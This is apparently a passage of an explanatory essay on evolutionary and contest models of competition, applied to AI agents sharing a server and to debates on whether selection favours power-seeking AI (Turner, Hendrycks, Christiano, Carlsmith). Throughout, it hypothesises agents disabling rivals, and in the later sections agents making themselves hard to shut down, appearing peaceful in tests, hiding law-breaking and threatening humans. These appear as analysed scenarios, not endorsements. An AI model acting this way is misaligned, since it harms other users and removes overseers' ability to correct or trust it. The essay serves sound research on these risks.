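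Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, generalised the point beyond genetics. In a finite population, a single newcomer noticeably changes everyone else's payoffs, so a strategy is stable only if no newcomer can do better than the agents whose payoffs it changes. Stable strategies raise an agent's own payoff and lower its competitors', and they are more spiteful in smaller populations. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, applied the idea to businesses and showed that a firm can give up some profit, making its own failure more likely, and still outlast its competitors if it hurts them more.

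The replicator equation leaves out this effect because it describes a population so large that one agent's attack doesn't move the average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, note that the standard equation rules out spite, and propose a version in which selection acts on local outcomes. *Spite and the scale of competition* adds that earlier models in which spite evolved often relied on an unstated assumption of local competition. N should therefore count only the agents that are compared with one another during selection. For example, eight agents may share a server while a million copies run elsewhere. If the developer ranks all million by units earned, the spiteful attacker has only lost 2.1 units, but if the server's owner replaces the worst of the eight, the attack helps the attacker.

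Even within the eight, the result depends on how agents are compared. Each of the six bystanders ends up 20 units ahead of the attacker, because it receives the same freed units without using any of its own on the attack. If users copy only the best performer, they will copy a bystander. Spite does better under a rule that removes the worst performers, because the victim is now the worst performer.

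Patel and colleagues object to calling this spite. They measure success by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood, and when places in the next generation are limited, harming competitors leaves more places for the attacker's own young. The server example fits their description, because over the ten hours the attacker's holdings fall from 125 units to 122.9 but its share of everything the agents hold rises from 12.50 to 12.54 percent. If shares determine how many copies each agent leaves, the attack is selfish. The disagreement is about classification, since both ways of accounting predict the same attacks. But the classification matters for predicting whom an agent will attack, because on their analysis true spite requires an actor to tell kin from non-kin, so that the harm falls on strangers and the benefit goes to relatives.

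Copies of a program could meet that requirement. Suppose 20 agents share the server and eight are copies of one program that recognise each other. A copy that disables a non-copy uses 20 units and gets back 2.6. The eight copies together gain 21.1, which is more than the attack used, although the attacker itself loses heavily. In a group this size, no agent acting only for itself would attack if it had to use 20 units.

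The same paper discusses resource capture in the form of "super-territories", which are larger than their owners need. Earlier theorists had suggested that animals hold them to spite their neighbours. In the model that Patel and colleagues re-examined, the territory size that evolves is inversely proportional to both the cost of holding land and the number of animals, so halving the population doubles the territory each animal tries to take. An agent that reserves more computing power than it can use may likewise benefit from leaving rivals short, and the benefit is greatest when rivals are few.

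Imitation can spread spite as well. In the model from *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, agents choose whom to visit, and two "social" agents earn 1 each when they meet. A spiteful agent that visits a social one earns b and leaves its host with c, where c is smaller than b. Everyone prefers to visit social agents, so a lone spiteful agent meets only them. Suppose b is 0.8 and c is 0.2. A host with one other meeting, with a social agent, averages 0.6 per meeting. That is less than its spiteful visitor earns, so the host may copy it. A host with four other meetings, all with social agents, averages 0.84 and has no reason to copy the visitor. Hosts with few other partners are therefore the most likely to become spiteful.

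### Killer bacteria

Bacteria offer a physical test of whether it matters who gets the victim's resources. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill related bacteria. A cell releases its colicin by bursting, which usually kills it, but other cells of its strain carry an immunity gene and survive. Only a small fraction of a colony's cells burst at any time.

The benefit of killing rivals depends on the habitat. *Temperate Bacterial Viruses as Double-Edged Swords in Bacterial Warfare* explains that killing on a solid surface frees nutrients close to the killer's relatives, while in a well-mixed liquid those nutrients are equally available to every cell. The surface roughly matches a server rule that lets the attacker's side keep the freed share, and the liquid roughly matches one that splits it among everyone. *The effects of spatial structure, frequency dependence and resistance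 evolution* reports that when Chao and Levin compared the two habitats in 1981, toxin producers invaded a sensitive population on agar plates from a starting share of only 0.1 percent of the cells, but needed about 10 percent in shaken liquid.

The result agrees in direction with the server calculation, but the experiment also changes how much toxin builds up. Toxin accumulates around a cluster of producers on a plate, whereas liquid carries it away, so a few producers in a flask kill very little. The server model has no such minimum number of attackers because a single attacker can always disable a rival. It would have one if disabling a well-protected agent took several attackers at once. Spatial separation can also work against killers. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* describes how separate patches protect sensitive cells because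 the killing happens only along the borders.

The outcome changes again when some cells are resistant to the toxin. Resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones because the mutations that block the toxin also interfere with taking up nutrients. They still grow faster than killers, whose growth is slowed by making the toxin. Killers therefore displace sensitive cells, sensitive cells displace resistant ones, and resistant cells displace killers, as in rock–paper–scissors.

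Biologists grew all three strains together for a week, or about 66 bacterial generations. On undisturbed plates all three survived in patches, with each strain displacing another across the surface. In shaken flasks the killers wiped out the sensitive cells, the resistant cells then outgrew the killers, and only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. When the researchers mixed the cells on the plates at each daily transfer, the result was much the same, which suggests that the cause was mixing rather than the liquid. Kirkup and Riley, in *Antibiotic-mediated antagonism leads to a bacterial game of rock–paper–scissors in vivo*, reported the same kind of cycle in living hosts.

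So the killers beat the sensitive cells but still disappeared from the flasks. Attacking software could fail in the same way if it removes every undefended rival and then competes with defended agents that don't spend resources on weapons. This depends on defence using fewer resources than attack. Otherwise, the defended agents would grow more slowly and wouldn't displace the attackers.

### Spending on a fight

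So far an attack has had a fixed price and has always worked. In many conflicts each side chooses how much to spend, and spending more only improves its chances. A contest success function turns each side's spending into its chance of winning, or into its share of the prize. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. If agent *i* spends x_i, its chance of winning is

x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r).

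When the exponent r is 1, an agent that accounts for 60 percent of all spending wins 60 percent of the time. A larger r gives the biggest spender a larger advantage. Losers don't get their spending back.

Suppose two agents compete for 100 units and r is 1. If both spend 25, each expects to win 50, for a net gain of 25. Neither can do better by changing its spending alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. With n equal agents, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize in equilibrium. Ten agents would therefore spend 9 units each, or 90 in total, and each would expect a net gain of 1.

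Selection on relative payoff pushes spending higher. If one of the two agents raises its spending from 25 to 30, its chance of winning rises to 54.5 percent, but its expected payoff falls from 25 to 24.55. Its rival's falls from 25 to 20.45, a loss about ten times as large. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) shows that evolutionarily stable spending differs from the Nash equilibrium and can exceed the value of the prize. When r is 1, stable total spending equals the value of the prize, however many contestants there are. When r is 1.5, two contestants together spend 150 units on a prize worth 100.

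Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, reinterprets this apparently absurd result by arguing that contestants that care about relative payoff behave exactly like ordinary payoff-maximisers in a contest where the losers supply the prize. With two agents, the winner then gains 100 units and the loser loses 100, so 200 units are at stake, and spending never exceeds that amount.

Two agents that care only about their own payoffs will spend 50 units in total when they compete for a new block of 100. If the winner instead takes the 100 units from the loser, they will spend 100 in total, even without spite. Capture therefore doubles the waste when two agents compete, but with ten agents, where the losers share the loss, it raises total spending only from 90 to 100.

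Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) show in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* that when both contestants put a negative value on each other's payoff, both end up materially worse off. For r = 1, selection leads two contestants to a stable level of spending at which each can expect to be left with zero, a result neither would choose when they could have had 25 each.

The formula also affects whether peace is possible. Under Tullock's version, if nobody spends anything, a single agent can win the whole prize with a tiny outlay, so a disarmed population never lasts. Corchón's *The theory of contests* describes an alternative from the economist Jack Hirshleifer in which only the difference in spending matters. In that version x_i^r becomes e^(k·x_i), where k measures how decisive the difference is. Suppose two agents compete for 100 units and k is 0.03. If neither has spent anything, the first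 unit of spending raises an agent's chance of winning by about 0.75 percentage points, which is worth 0.75 units. That is less than the unit spent, so peace is stable. Once k exceeds 0.04, the first unit brings in more than one unit and peace breaks down. Which version suits a server depends on whether an undefended agent is certain to lose or may survive a small attack through luck or the attacker's mistakes.

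Disabling a rival before the contest starts leaves fewer rivals to fight later. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, each of n rivals has an expected payoff of V/n², where V is the prize. For a prize of 100, removing one of ten rivals raises the expected payoff of each of the others from 1 to about 1.2. Removing one of three raises it from about 11.1 to 25. An agent that removes its only remaining rival goes from 25 to 100, because it gets the prize without a fight. The incentive to eliminate rivals therefore grows as the group shrinks, which makes the group more dangerous for the members that are left.

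### Producing and seizing

The prize in these contests exists whatever the contestants do. But on a server, agents also use units to do paid work, and units used for fighting can't do that work. Hirshleifer modelled this choice by letting each side divide its resources between production and fighting. The two sides' output goes into a common pool, and a contest success function determines each side's share.

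Suppose two agents have 100 units each, every unit of productive work yields one unit of output, and Tullock's formula applies with r = 1. If neither fights, they produce 200 and can take 100 each. But each can then claim more of the pool by moving units from production to fighting. They reach equilibrium when both put 50 into fighting, which cuts output to 100 and leaves each with 50. In general, the share of resources that goes into fighting is r/(1 + r), so more decisive weapons, meaning a higher r, leave both sides poorer. When r is 2, the share rises to two-thirds and each agent receives about 33.

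An agent that starts with more resources doesn't necessarily end up with more. If one agent has 140 units and the other has 60, both still put 50 into fighting when r is 1. The richer agent produces 90 and the poorer one 10, and they split the total equally. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. It arises because the poorer agent gives up little by fighting, while the richer one would sacrifice its own productive work. The paradox weakens when r is 2. The poorer agent puts all 60 units into fighting, and the richer one puts in about 66 and takes 55 percent of an output of only 74. Both results assume that rivals can seize everything an agent produces, and an agent that can protect its output has much less reason to arm.

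de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, examined whether fighters could survive among producers in an evolving population. They placed 10,000 agents on a grid, each with four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 1 each from a meeting. A defector earned slightly more from a cooperator, which then got nothing. A fighter forced its neighbour into a contest under Tullock's formula, and the winner took the loser's stake. Every agent staked the same fraction of its wealth in its contests, and 10 percent of all wealth decayed each round. Agents tended to copy the strategy of richer neighbours.

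With r at 0.45, fighters died out when agents staked less than about 40 percent of their wealth. Above that level, defectors disappeared and fighters coexisted with cooperators. Where the temptation to defect was low, the fighters' share peaked at just over 40 percent of the population, when stakes were about 80 percent of wealth. It fell at higher stakes because fighters lost too much when they were beaten. Fighters also helped cooperators survive at levels of temptation where defectors would otherwise have taken over.

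Fighters only move wealth from one agent to another, so they depend on others to produce it. The same is true of defectors once there are no cooperators left to exploit. When temptation was high enough to eliminate the cooperators, the remaining agents competed for a stock that decayed toward zero, which the researchers call a "dead economy". A strategy can be the most common in such a population even while every agent using it is running out of resources.

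Their most surprising result is that fighters couldn't survive at any stake once r, which sets how decisive the contests are, rose above about 0.6. Cooperators were richer than fighters on average, so a formula that rewards the bigger spender protected them. This is almost the reverse of Hirshleifer's two-sided model, where a higher r makes everyone fight more. The results differ because the two models let agents adjust different things. On the grid, producers automatically stake their wealth when a fighter challenges them, and don't have to stop producing to do so. The grid model also leaves out the destruction that makes fights wasteful in other models, and no agent can disable another. A fighter that loses a contest gives up some wealth and can copy a cooperator in the next round.

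### When there are three contestants

Removing one agent can change the relative chances of winning between two others. Under Tullock's formula, those relative chances stay the same if spending stays fixed, so an agent with twice another's chance of winning still has twice its chance after a third leaves. Corchón criticises this assumption with the example of a sports league. Team 1 always does better than Team 2 when they play each other, but its results against Team 3 vary, and it wins the league only half the time. If Team 3 drops out, Team 1 always wins the league, so Team 2 is worse off without Team 3, even though it usually beats that team.

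A puzzle about a three-way duel shows how this can favour the weakest agent. Three agents take turns shooting, in a randomly chosen order that repeats until one is left. The strongest hits its target every time, the middle one 80 percent of the time and the weakest 50 percent of the time. Any agent may miss on purpose.

The two more accurate agents aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest threat. The weakest does best by missing on purpose until one of them is eliminated, because it then gets the first shot at the survivor. If it hit the strongest, it would face the middle agent's next shot and survive only one time in nine. If it hit the middle agent, the strongest would certainly kill it.

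In half of all orders, the strongest shoots before the middle agent and kills it. The weakest then has one shot, with an even chance. In the other half, the middle agent shoots first. It hits the strongest 80 percent of the time, and the weakest then wins the remaining duel with a probability of 5/9. When the middle agent misses, the strongest kills it, and the weakest again has an even chance. Its overall chance of survival is

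½ × ½ + ½ × (0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × ½) = 47/90,

or about 52 percent. The strongest survives 30 percent of the time and the middle agent 18 percent.

The exact figures depend on the rules, but the weakest agent doesn't need turn-taking to survive. If all three agents shoot simultaneously in each round and each aims at its more accurate rival, the weakest survives 90 percent of the time. It is protected because the others consider it a minor threat. It would lose that protection if the strong agents could agree to remove it first, or if attacking a weak rival took so few resources that they didn't have to choose between targets. The result also doesn't mean that weakness spreads, because copies of the weakest agent that meet only each other have no stronger rivals to draw fire away from them.

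A third competitor can also change which balance between attack and defence is best. *Strategic tradeoffs in competitor dynamics on adaptive networks* (Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues, 2016) models competitors that divide a fixed effort between holding their own units and capturing others'. When two competitors start with equal holdings, one that splits its effort evenly can't be beaten. But it dies out if it faces two opponents more aggressive than itself at once, even though it would hold a majority against either of them alone.

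In the model with two competitors, when both put enough effort into defending what they hold, one of them always loses everything, because each captured unit strengthens its new owner's defences and becomes harder to recover. If one puts 90 percent of its effort into defence and the other 60 percent, the first needs to start with over 80 percent of the units to avoid extinction. Two aggressive competitors, by contrast, keep taking units from each other and both survive. A competitor whose only goal is survival may do best by putting all its effort into attack. These results apply only when units are captured, not when they are disabled.

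### First strikes, deterrence and defence

In the server example, now with two agents, each agent receives 50 units an hour. Disabling the other for ten hours takes 20 units and brings in 500. If the victim can't respond, the attacker gains 480 units and the victim loses 500, so attacking first is better whatever the other agent plans to do. If both try at once and each has an even chance of being faster, each loses 10 units on average. Both would be better off if neither attacked, but each still has an incentive to attack first.

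The possibility of retaliation can remove that reason. Suppose a disabled agent has a backup that disables the attacker in return with probability q. If this happens, the attacker loses its own 500 units as well as the 20 it spent. Attacking first is then worthwhile only if q is below 48 percent. With N agents, if the survivors divide the freed share equally, the threshold is 1/N − c(N − 1)/(TR), which is 19 percent for four agents. A larger group is easier to deter because each attacker gains less. But if each attacker among the four keeps its victim's whole share, the threshold rises to 46 percent.

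Deterrence can also fail because of fear, since an agent that would rather keep the peace may still attack if it thinks its rival is about to. The table gives the average results for two agents, compared with peace, and assumes that an agent that strikes first always acts before its rival.

| Chance that the victim retaliates | Result of striking first | Result of being struck first | Striking first is better if the chance of an imminent attack exceeds |
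|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | −510 | 4% |
| 60% | −120 | −512 | 23% |
| 90% | −420 | −518 | 81% |

At 50 percent, neither agent wants a fight, but a 5 percent suspicion of attack is enough to start one. Retaliation that barely deters a rival seeking gain does little to reassure one that fears attack. A reliable backup helps both agents because it makes waiting to see whether an alarm is false less risky.

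Retaliation fails as a deterrent if the victim can't identify the attacker. A backup that works 90 percent of the time but identifies the attacker in only half of cases gives an effective q of 45 percent, which is below the threshold for two agents. Retaliation also fails if the attack destroys the backup, so an agent has a stronger incentive to attack if it can disable a rival completely than if it can only damage the rival.

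The victim may also have no reason to carry out its threat, because retaliating uses another 20 units and gains it nothing while it is disabled. A reasoning agent that cares only about its own units might therefore not retaliate, and a rival that foresees this won't be deterred. An automatic response solves this problem by removing the choice, but risks responding to accidents. With two agents, selection on relative payoff also solves it, because the attacker loses far more than 20 units. With four agents it doesn't, because the two bystanders take over everything the attacker loses. The victim's competitors then have as many units on average as before, while the victim has 20 fewer.

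Defence works differently, by making an attack less likely to succeed. With four agents and equal division, a successful attack brings 83.3 units, so attackers give up if fewer than 24 percent of their attempts succeed. If the attacker keeps the whole freed share, defences have to keep the success rate below 8 percent. With seven agents and equal division, they only have to keep it below 84 percent. Agents in large groups can therefore protect themselves with fairly weak defences, provided that no agent can claim the victim's whole share. Defending one agent may also just divert attackers to a less protected neighbour, in which case each agent has to keep up with the others' defences regardless of the overall risk. If all four agents each spent 20 units on protection every ten hours, they would use 80 of the 1,000 units available, even if no one attacked.

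An operator can reduce the incentive more easily by leaving the victim's units idle until it recovers. An attacker that only wants more units for itself then gains nothing and loses the units it used to attack. But an attacker that benefits from a higher payoff relative to the average still gains, because the victim's loss lowers that average. With four agents, the average falls by 83.3 units, while the attack uses 20. Spiteful attacks therefore remain worthwhile in groups of up to seven agents.

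## Arguments about whether competition favours power-seeking AI

An agent on the shared server attacks only if it wants what the attack brings. One that needs five units for a small job has no use for 50, and gains nothing by disabling its neighbours unless they threaten its five units. Several researchers expect advanced AI agents to be harder to satisfy. Some argue that power is useful for almost any goal, and others that agents that seek power are more likely to survive competition. Both groups use "power" to mean roughly the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, which money, computing power and control over other agents all provide.

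### Unrelated goals that need the same resources

An agent that sorts files and an agent that forecasts the weather have unrelated goals, but both need computing power, and neither can work once it is shut down. Researchers call such widely useful things convergent instrumental goals. The argument that conflict follows has three premises: power helps with almost any goal, capable agents pursue whatever helps them, and one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. If all three hold, capable agents will compete for power even when their goals are unrelated.

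Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a measure of power in 2021, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out in detail. An agent's power is the average, over many randomly chosen goals, of the best result it could reach from its present position. Suppose an agent will pick one of n places and stay there, and each place has a random value between 0 and 1. The best of n such values averages n/(n + 1), so an agent with one available place has a power of 0.5, one with three has 0.75, and one with nine has 0.9. Shutdown leaves an agent with only one possible future, so for most randomly chosen goals the agent does better by avoiding it.

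Jacob Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, extended the measure to several agents. He defined an agent's power as the best average reward it could get while the others keep their current strategies. He applied this to constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' powers add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

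For example, suppose one agent holds a block of 100 units with two entrances and can guard only one. Another agent can try one entrance, and takes the block if it finds no guard there. If the owner always guards the left entrance and the attacker always tries the left, the owner keeps its 100 units. But the attacker could also have 100 by trying the right. Their powers add up to 200, although only 100 units exist, because the attacker has a chance to exploit the owner's mistake of always guarding the same entrance. If both choose an entrance by tossing a coin, neither can average more than 50 whatever it does, and the total falls to 100.

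Stavrianos takes this as a sign that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. However, players' goals already conflict in a constant-sum game, so the theorem can't show that unrelated goals lead to conflict. And in the example, total power falls even though no one seizes a unit or disables a rival.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) dropped the assumption of opposed interests. They put two simulated agents in a maze with 31 open cells and drew each agent's rewards independently at random. The first agent, representing a human, learned the best behaviour for each of many sets of rewards, and the researchers then froze its behaviour. The second, representing an AI that learns much faster, learned to do as well as possible against that frozen behaviour. The researchers calculated both agents' power for all 961 combinations of positions and measured the correlation between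 the two. A negative correlation means that positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

In the first version, the agents could walk through each other. In a second version, they couldn't occupy the same cell, so one could block the other's path. The researchers also varied how far ahead the agents looked by changing how much value a reward loses with each step of delay.

| Weight on a reward one step later | Correlation when agents can overlap | Correlation when they can't |
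|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Both lost freedom of movement when they stood side by side, so both benefited from keeping apart. Blocking worsened the conflict between far-sighted agents, because the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's power was highest in the positions where it could do this. The effect appeared quite suddenly, once the weight on the next step's reward rose above about 0.9. Foresight eased the conflict when the agents could overlap, but the ability to block cancelled that benefit.

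On a smaller, nine-cell grid, the conflict disappeared once the two agents' rewards had a correlation of about 0.2. So agents may need partly shared goals, not just unrelated ones, to avoid getting in each other's way.

Two features of the set-up make conflict more likely than it might be elsewhere. First, rewards depend on where both agents stand, so each agent cares about the other's position even when they can't touch, as if an agent on the server cared which jobs its neighbours ran. Second, the human never adapts to the AI, so it can't learn to stay out of the corridor. The correlations also describe how useful positions are on average over many goals, so they don't show what an agent with one particular goal would do.

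In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks when an agent with unknown goals would choose the more powerful position. He describes each position by the gambles it makes available. If one position offers every gamble that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it improves on the other in every direction, as a position with a large supply of extra computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

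Most real choices give an agent some options and take away others. Suppose three outcomes are possible. One kind of access lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 60 percent, leaving the others at 20 percent each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome will choose the first kind, which guarantees a good result, over the second, which gives an 80 percent chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second kind, because it gives a 60 percent chance of that outcome instead of 50 percent. Predicting which access such agents are more likely to want therefore requires knowing something about their goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

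He concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, and much less so for agents among many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The contest models give a similar result, since the incentive to remove a rival is greatest when only one is left.

Tarsney also questions whether power must come at another's expense. If each friend in a group would accept any pizza topping another suggested, every one of them has complete control over the order. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Four agents that together want 160 units from a server are in that position if it yields 100, but not if it yields 200.

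Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that they will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that only the third claim supports the warnings of catastrophe, and that the formal results fall far short of establishing it. For example, more money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

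Thorstad also objects to counting goals. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with nine connected states where the agent only counts sheep. By the formula above, these nine states give a power of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for three useful places, so most random goals would favour counting sheep. Either designers can neutralise dangerous agents by offering them many pointless activities, or the number of options is a poor guide to what agents want. Thorstad leans toward the second view. An agent follows the goals it has, and it remains to be shown that training gives agents anything like a random selection of goals.

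As evidence that language models weigh other concerns, he reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when a rival holds units it needs. His main objection is stronger, but it concerns the goals agents start with. If power-seeking agents are copied more often, they could become common even if few agents started with goals that led them to seek power.

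### Natural selection and selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes this argument from selection. It runs as follows:

1. Natural selection acts on any population with variation, heredity and differential propagation.
2. AI development meets all three conditions.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the mechanisms that produce altruism among humans are unlikely to protect humans from AIs.
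4. Competition between companies and between countries weakens the human control that could counteract selection.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, in the sense that they will promote the spread of their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

The second premise is easy to support, because developers build many different agents and popular ones spread. New models resemble old ones even when developers train them from scratch, because they reuse successful designs and data. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, Chrome spread, and Microsoft eventually built its new browser on the same technology.

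To support the third premise, he imagines two AIs, one that is easy to switch off and one that has become part of a firm's daily operations. The firm is more likely to keep the second, so selection favours AIs that are hard to remove. He also expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform one that must never break the law, because the first agent has more options.

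Extra options can hurt an agent that has competitors, though they can't hurt one that acts alone and chooses well. In the three-way duel, the best shooter's strongest rival targets it first. An agent known to break the law may likewise lose customers or access. Hendrycks's example therefore works only if the agent hides its willingness to break the law, or if nobody can respond.

The fourth premise rests partly on history. Hendrycks points out that early chess programs followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas modern systems learn in ways that their developers don't fully understand. Developers accepted this loss of control because the newer methods performed better. This is an example of competition overriding a safety property, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are selfish.

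Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks argues verbally when he could have used the many formal models in evolutionary biology and economics. The objection matters because the three conditions, which wheat and sheepdogs also meet, only establish that selection occurs. Whether selfishness spreads depends on the payoffs, which vary with factors such as who gets a disabled agent's resources and how many agents share the server.

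Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, develop the comparison with domestic animals. They accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for Darwinian evolution, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical Darwinian cases, traits pass from parents to offspring and change in small, unplanned steps. AI developers borrow improvements from unrelated systems, redesign whole systems at once, and can partly foresee the results. With this control, they can select for docility and obedience, as animal breeders do. Intense competition between firms therefore doesn't have to produce aggressive AI, just as competition between dog breeders doesn't have to produce vicious dogs.

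The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as a general description of evolution, has room for both views. If z is a trait and w is the number of copies an agent leaves, the average of the trait changes by

[Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)] / (average of w).

The first term, a covariance, is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term averages the change in the trait between an agent and its copies.

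Suppose half of all agents attack their rivals, and attackers leave an average of 1.2 copies each while the others leave 1. If copies behave like their originals, the share of attackers rises from 50 to 54.5 percent in one generation. If developers instead retrain a quarter of the attackers' copies to be peaceful, the share falls to 40.9 percent, even though attackers still leave more copies. Retraining one in twelve would hold the share at 50 percent.

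So human correction can outweigh a considerable advantage in copying if developers can recognise attackers and want to correct them, but neither condition is certain to hold. Hendrycks observes that an AI can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful, and selection would favour attackers that look peaceful in tests. Developers also have less reason to retrain an agent whose attacks harm only other firms' jobs.

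Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing between AI systems weakens natural selection, because it mixes lines of descent and an agent's success no longer determines what its successors are like. But borrowing can also spread a harmful habit among agents that never reproduce.

They do agree with Hendrycks that the result could be very dangerous if superintelligent AIs "go feral", meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. In 2026, *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, challenged the more reassuring view, as Boudry describes in *What Does AI Want?* Since both sides fear unsupervised reproduction, much of the disagreement is about how likely people are to lose control of AI reproduction.

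Hammond and colleagues give a narrower account of selection pressures, which doesn't require AIs to reproduce. The pressures come from what training rewards and from the choices of people who deploy and use agents. Competition may have favoured aggression, vengefulness and deceit in humans, and competitive training could do the same in AI, especially where agents have directly opposed objectives or developers score agents on relative payoff. Models can also learn hostile tendencies from human writing, without competing with other agents. And competition may push agents to develop abilities that nobody intended, such as skill at deception. An experimenter can test each of these pressures separately, for example by changing only the scoring rule.

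### Copying a competitor's strategy

Even if behaving unselfishly puts agents at a disadvantage, unselfish agents could imitate their rivals until the competition ends. An agent that wants to cure diseases can gather money and computing power just as one that wants to make paperclips can, and spend them on medicine later. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines how far this reasoning can go, using "stealing" to mean copying a rival's plan.

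The AI researcher Jessica Taylor put forward an argument about unit-sum games, in which the players' shares always add up to one. Suppose humans control 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1 percent. Suppose also that the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can copy whatever the AI does and gain influence equally well, then by symmetry all 100 parties have the same expected share of influence over the future. The AI therefore expects to end up with 1 percent, and the humans together with 99 percent.

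Its conclusion is sensitive to small differences in growth. If the AI started with 1 percent of resources and its holdings grew by 10 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 5 percent, the two sides would be equal after about 99 years. The conclusion depends just as much on the starting shares. A commenter on Christiano's essay asks how humans would come to hold 99 percent, since unaligned AIs would probably get most of the resources if people deployed them without having solved alignment.

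Christiano lists eleven ways in which copying a rival's strategy could fail. He considers alignment the most important. If developers can build powerful AI only with certain goals, people with other goals can't copy the strategy of building one. The same kind of problem arises whenever some goals are easier to pursue than others. Institutions may work more effectively toward simple short-term metrics, and simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated values. Agents with precisely stated goals may also find it easier to make agreements with each other. In each case, an agent with a harder goal makes slower progress even if it understands its rival's plan.

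Threats cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the party with 1 percent threatens to destroy everything, including its own share, unless it receives half. The majority keeps 50 percent if it gives in, and 99 percent if it refuses and the threat isn't carried out, so giving in is better whenever the chance of destruction exceeds about 49.5 percent. The majority can't copy the threat effectively because it has far more to lose. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, but says it could be "a big deal".

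Humans are also vulnerable because they need food, clean air and time to decide what they want. An AI with no interest in these things can threaten them, and humans may have nothing comparable to threaten in return. Christiano adds that machines depend on complex infrastructure, so they could be at a disadvantage too.

Humans may also choose to spend resources on living well now. If an AI with 1 percent of all resources puts everything it has into influencing the future, and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of that effort is about 9 percent. Christiano regards this as mainly a one-time advantage, which a majority might offset by taxing those who save.

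In the discussion under the essay, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's judgement will inherit the user's mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against an unaligned competitor. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI that follows what its user would want on reflection, including advice about which resources will be useful later. They disagreed about whether an AI can be as shrewd as its rivals and still leave people in control.

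Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be a useful starting point. He points out that a large coalition doesn't have to match its rivals' strategies, because it can stop them. On the server, 99 agents could guard against the hundredth or persuade the operator to remove it. This would defeat a threat if they acted before the hundredth agent could carry it out, but the majority would then be relying on limiting competition for its safety rather than on competing well.

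### Values that care only for growth

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith assumes that alignment works and that AI does all the labour, so people don't need to be efficient workers. He asks whether agents that care about things like happiness, beauty and preventing suffering could still lose to agents with other values.

He first sets aside contests that leave everyone worse off, such as an arms race. No participant wants the waste for its own sake, and all of them would benefit from a reliable agreement to keep smaller arsenals, though such an agreement may be hard to reach.

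Carlsmith's "locusts" value growth and consumption for their own sake and have no plans for the resources they acquire. A paperclip maximiser that reached a new galaxy would want to keep most of it for paperclips, whereas a locust would burn all of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. If burning galaxies brings even a small advantage, agents that want to use them can't copy the strategy without destroying the resources they wanted. They also can't offer the locust a better deal, because it prefers the outcome they want to avoid.

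Less exotic values could also bring advantages. Some agents will lie or exploit others while their competitors refuse to, and some will act without checking whether their plans cause suffering. Agents that care about frail biological humans also have to protect them. These differences would remain even if the agents were equally intelligent.

A questioner in the discussion objected that such failures don't consistently favour bad values, since a bad agent may also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith agreed that he was free to pick the most competitive opponent from all possible value systems, and called this "a little cheat-sy". Actual competition might never produce a locust. But he argues that selection can work gradually. Agents that begin to value money or influence for their own sake may do slightly better than those that treat them as means, so a population could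 move toward locusts without anyone designing one.

Another questioner suggested that markets reward whatever people want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to wants according to how much money is behind them, so if agents that want staples have most of the money, the market will produce staples very efficiently.

A common reply to the locust argument is that defence may be easier than attack. In a comment published with the talk, one commenter puts the chance of this at about 80 percent for conflicts over space, and so estimates that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent. These numbers are guesses, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare. The commenter also assumes that all of the future's value is lost if attack is easier and none is lost if defence is.

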